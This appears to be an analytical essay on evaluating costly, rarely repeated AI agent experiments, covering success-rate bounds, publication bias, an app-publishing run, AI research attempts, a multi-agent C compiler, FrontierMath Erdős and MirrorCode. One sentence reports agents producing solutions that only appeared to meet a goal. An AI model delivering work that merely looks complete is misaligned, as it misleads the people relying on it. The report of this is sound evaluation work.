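From one success alone, we can't tell whether the agent would nearly always publish its app or usually fail. The transcript gives some more evidence because it shows the agent completing many separate steps, but most of those steps also happened only once. The dry runs can't be added to the count because they stopped before submission.

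For an early warning, 5% may be enough. At a true success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Someone who can keep trying will therefore probably succeed. But the same calculation is a reason to be cautious about published demonstrations. If an agent fails 19 times out of 20, a team that made 20 attempts and showed only the best one would still have a success to show 64% of the time.

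Estimating the average success rate would take many more runs. If the true rate were near 50%, measuring it to within ten percentage points would take about 96 runs. Each would cost about $1,000 and add another test app to Apple's review queue.

A single failed run is just as uninformative about the success rate, since it leaves a 95% upper confidence bound of 95%. But one genuine success proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions, so best-case testing is much better at showing that a capability exists than that it doesn't.

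### When only successes are published

The 5% bound assumes that the team would have published a failure too. Suppose 20 teams each try a different task, and the agent has a 5% chance of succeeding at each. On average, one team will succeed. If only successful teams publish, readers will see a perfect record, and each report will show only that the agent's chance was above zero.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with research papers written by AI. Some developers test their systems by submitting papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know that an AI wrote them. An AI system can produce another paper for little money, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Peer review also depends heavily on luck. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers,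 they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An announced acceptance is therefore hard to interpret without the number of submissions. The company Sakana disclosed this number for its system AI Scientist-v2. It submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

The choice of task can also bias the record. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which published the essay on the app experiment, objected that evaluators could pick tasks with a clear endpoint and skip messier ones without saying so. The reader also asked how many kinds of app the team had tried first. Kapoor and colleagues report only the two dry runs and the full run, and they deliberately chose a simple app. Their result therefore applies to simple apps that Apple's reviewers accept without objection.

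Evaluators could remove much of this bias by announcing each task before running it and reporting the result, whatever it is. CRUX has at least published a clear failure, in its study of AI research.

### Objections to assisted tests

The most obvious objection is that human help makes it unclear who did the work. For the app, this is largely resolved by the record of interventions that Kapoor and colleagues ask for. Readers can see from it that most of the help was approving a dialog or restarting a program, and that none of it involved designing or submitting the app.

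Records are less useful when the help concerns the problem itself. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of similar experiments includes one in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone, producing solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. That success shows what a person and an agent can do together, but we can't tell from a log of the conversation how much the agent would have managed with less guidance.

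One or two runs also can't rank models. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%. If each gets a single run, the better agent wins only 42% of the time, they tie 46% of the time, and the worse agent wins 12% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit. Anyone choosing between models still needs a benchmark.

No one can repeat the run exactly, either. Apple may change its forms, its reviewers may be stricter, and future agents may find accounts of this experiment online. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as a drawback that comes with realistic testing. They released the logs so that outsiders can check their conclusions and look for behaviour they missed, but the logs don't show whether a second attempt would succeed.

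There are detailed cost figures for the app experiment, but one full run isn't enough to estimate the success rate per dollar or the pass@k that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. A cheaper version could be repeated to estimate both. For example, having the agent check for Apple's reply once a day would cut most of the cost of a run, and a few successful repetitions would quickly raise the lower bound on the success rate.

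### Agents attempt AI research

CRUX's study of AI research, listed as its second in MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), ended in failure despite a similar set-up. Kirgis and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Since neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

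For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original papers' authors then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("strong reject").

A pass rate would record two zeros. According to AI as Normal Technology, the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and found that the agents had done all the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Close study of the logs therefore raised the estimate of the agents' engineering ability.

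It didn't fix the research. The agents began with ideas that the original authors found reasonable, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and soon gave up on the most ambitious ones. In the detector run, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Each agent could ask a subagent to review its draft as a conference referee would, but over fifteen rounds the subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

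Several incidental causes could have explained the failures, and the team had tried to remove them:

- **A software bug.** OpenClaw crashed because of a conflict with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team added an automatic reset, which cost the agent some of its accumulated context each time. There were 14 resets in the detector run and five in the personality run, but both papers had much the same weaknesses.
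- **Too little time or money.** The team extended the deadline by 24 hours. Both agents still finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Poor presentation.** The team asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. The reviewers still found them unclear.
- **An unsuitable scaffold.** The team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

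The Codex run isn't a clean test, because the agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had used most of it by the time it began to scale up a promising approach. Kirgis and colleagues also did less work on the Codex scaffold than on OpenClaw. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research. A better model or scaffold might therefore have done better.

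There were again too few runs to say much about a success rate. If each paper had the same chance of acceptance, two rejections would be compatible with any chance up to 78%. The collaborators' median forecast had been a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and an agent with that chance would fail twice in a row about half the time. The stronger evidence is that the papers were far below the standard and similar mistakes appeared with a different model and scaffold.

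The graders and the team may also have been biased. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, so a failure fitted their expectations. The team published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the study that was still unpublished. The team plans further tests with more papers and newer models, and wants people who disagree with them to join the core team.

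## Why the largest experiments are run once: the C compiler and its price

Publishing the iPhone app cost about $1,000, so a determined team could afford to try it a few more times. The largest experiments are much harder to repeat. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, the computer scientist who had pointed out Opus 4.5's higher CORE-Bench score, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

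### What sixteen agents built

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own container with its own copy of the project. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. It then did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file, after which a loop started a new session in a fresh container. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million.

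They produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it also had serious limitations:

- Starting Linux on x86 processors requires a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it hands this step to GCC, an established free compiler.
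- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- The code it generates is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- It builds many projects but not all, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking parts that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, at least with his set-up.

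Kapoor and colleagues note that enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents had managed before, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was closer to the enthusiasts. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

### The human work around the agents

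Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He collected test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He kept the test output short so it wouldn't fill the agents' context windows. The agents couldn't tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. When new features began to break old ones near the end of the project, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes.

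Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents reached Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or program, but compiling Linux was a single task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further rounds could narrow down which ones. The agents could then work on different bugs at the same time.

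Without this help, the experiment might have failed in a way that looked like a limit of the model. But the help went beyond restarting a crashed server, because finding the faulty file is part of debugging a compiler. The experiment therefore shows what Opus 4.6 can do when an expert designs its tests, which is a weaker result than "sixteen agents wrote a compiler" suggests.

Carlini has used the project several times to test successive Claude 4 models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. These comparisons roughly show progress between models, but they don't show how often any one model would succeed.

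### What an average would cost

The number of runs needed to estimate a success rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a success rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 runs, the number mentioned earlier for the iPhone app.

| Margin of error | Runs | Cost at $1,000 per run | Cost at $20,000 per run |
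|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | $24,000 | $480,000 |
| 10 points | 96 | $96,000 | $1.9 million |
| 5 points | 384 | $384,000 | $7.7 million |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the cost. If the success rate were near 90%, measuring it to within ten points would take only about 35 runs, but those runs would still cost $700,000 for the compiler, and the evaluator doesn't know the rate in advance.

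Comparing models costs even more. Suppose one model succeeds half the time and another 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 90 runs of each model, which would cost $3.6 million in total.

This money would buy an average for a single project. An evaluator interested in large software projects in general could instead run 96 different projects once each, for about the same token cost. But someone would have to write a specification and a set of tests for each project, and Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests.

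### Costs that the token bill leaves out

The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time, although most set-up work would not have to be repeated for a second run.

Expert review has to be repeated for every new system, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, thirty referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. If an expert spent 20 hours on each of 96 app runs at $100 an hour (the hours and the rate are invented), the review would cost $192,000, twice as much as the tokens.

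Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. Running the compiler experiment 96 times in sequence would take nearly four years, and running all 96 at once would require 1,536 agents. Money wouldn't speed up Apple's review of the app, and 96 parallel submissions could delay reviews for real developers.

### What repetition shows on cheap tasks

Short tasks are cheap enough to repeat that evaluators can measure directly how much results vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words) and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times.

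The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. Lowering the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't help, because small numerical differences in how the computers run a model still change its output. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and fixed the bug.

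Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they found, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine complete runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. An evaluator who runs each agent once can therefore easily mistake luck for a two-point improvement.

The 60,000 attempts used 25.6 billion tokens in total, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, the tokens used for one compiler would cover about 5,000 attempts, or ten complete runs of SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is rough because the two projects may count reread text differently. That many tokens can therefore produce either a fairly precise average on small bugs or one example of a large project.

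Large projects probably need repeated runs more than short tasks do. Bjarnason and colleagues expect chance differences to grow over longer tasks, because an early difference has more later steps to affect, but they didn't test this. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, provides some support. Its scores vary most on complex tasks that involve several applications. On one task, the same agent's score ranged from 0% to 68% of the available points, although the software started in the same state each time.

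### Two problems solved, or five

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, has both a fixed-budget score and a more expensive best case. It consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours, whichever comes first.

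GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, about as much as the compiler. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and changes to the agent. Astra solved five across all attempts, which together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
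|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's five solved problems out of 68 are a best-case result, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeded, however much it cost, and Epoch AI tried some problems more often than others. The other four models had no extra attempts, so nobody knows how many problems they would have solved with them. Comparing Astra's five with their zeros would mix differences between the models with differences in spending. Epoch AI therefore keeps Astra's official score at 3%.

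Judging by the extra attempts, a second run under the $300 limit would probably have solved the same two problems, 74 and 126, since every solution to them cost less than $300 and every solution to the other three cost more. Above that limit, luck also mattered, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. More money had little effect on most of the set. Epoch AI tried 56 of the other problems two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, and Astra solved none of them.

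OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software enforced the budget using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra had been given the wrong balance and may have paced its work accordingly. The error also means that the run must have cost more than $35,000, rather than the $20,000 that 68 attempts would have cost at the intended limit.

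Even with a correct budget, a test may miss some mathematical ability, because the agent has to find a proof and then translate it into Lean, and it could run out of money while translating a valid argument. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

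By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The solutions show that those 17 problems could be solved with enough effort, but they don't change what Astra could do for $300.

### Whether falling prices help

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices to measure how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, this cost fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. The estimated yearly factor is 5.3 for science questions and 11.7 for competition mathematics. It is 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate uses only 13 data points and is so uncertain that the cost may not have fallen at all.

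Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The two trends are compatible. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

Later estimates of the fall in price differ. In September 2026, Epoch AI put it at a factor of 13 per year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year, and could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI's estimate follows the cheapest way to complete a task, while Zhu's index covers models at all levels of quality. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't refute it.

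If the price of the compiler fell tenfold each year, a run would cost $2,000 after one year and $200 after two. Ninety-six runs would then cost $19,200, about what Carlini paid for one. If the price fell fivefold each year instead, ninety-six runs would cost $76,800 after two years. These calculations assume that prices for a two-week project fall as fast as prices for short questions, which nobody has shown.

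By then, though, the compiler would no longer be at the frontier. An evaluator who wanted to know the most that agents could do would choose a larger project, which would again be too expensive to repeat. Cheaper tokens therefore make it possible to measure average performance on tasks that used to be the hardest, but not on the hardest current ones.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models do the longest tasks they can complete half the time for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't grown. The rising bills therefore don't mean that agents are becoming uneconomical for a customer, who pays for a task once. But an evaluator who wants an average pays for 96 attempts, which at 3% each cost nearly three times as much as paying a person to do the task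 once.

Long tasks to repeat are also scarce. METR's collection has few very long ones, which made it even harder to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Cheaper models don't solve this, because somebody still has to design each task and estimate how long it would take a person.

### Getting more from a few runs

Evaluators can extract more information from each expensive run. One long run can show how performance changes with budget, although the result still depends partly on luck. Repeating the run a few times reduces the effect of luck. Two more compilers would have cost $40,000 and, if both had worked, would have raised the lower bound on the success rate from 5% to 37%.

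Partial credit can reduce the number of runs needed. If runs are scored between 0 and 1 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16 runs are enough to estimate the average score to within 0.1. For the compiler, that would cost about $320,000 instead of $1.9 million. The saving depends on the runs getting similar scores, which they didn't in the *SaaS-Bench* example. An average score also doesn't measure the success rate, since a compiler that passes 99% of its tests may still be unable to start Linux.

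The most ambitious remedy is to grade large projects automatically. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read its documentation and compare outputs. The grader then runs hundreds or thousands of tests, some hidden from the agent, and the new program must match the original exactly on all of them.

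Epoch AI reports that many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10 per attempt, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One run of a large MirrorCode task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model would presumably have failed with a $10 limit.

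For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. These 90 attempts would cost about $23,000 if each cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if each cost as much as the 19-day run. They also provide less information than attempts at 90 different programs would, because the 30 tasks come from only 15 programs, each rebuilt in two languages. If a model always succeeded or always failed at a given program, a score near 50% would estimate its success rate on similar programs with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, compared with about ten for 90 different programs.

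MirrorCode can still underestimate an agent. A run that needs 19 days would now hit the seven-day limit. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, but its rule counts them as failures. Scores could also be too high, because the original programs are open source and the models probably saw their code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

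The format suits only projects with an exact reference to copy. Carlini's agents had something similar in GCC, but when an agent publishes an app, neither the agent nor a grader has a finished version to compare it with.
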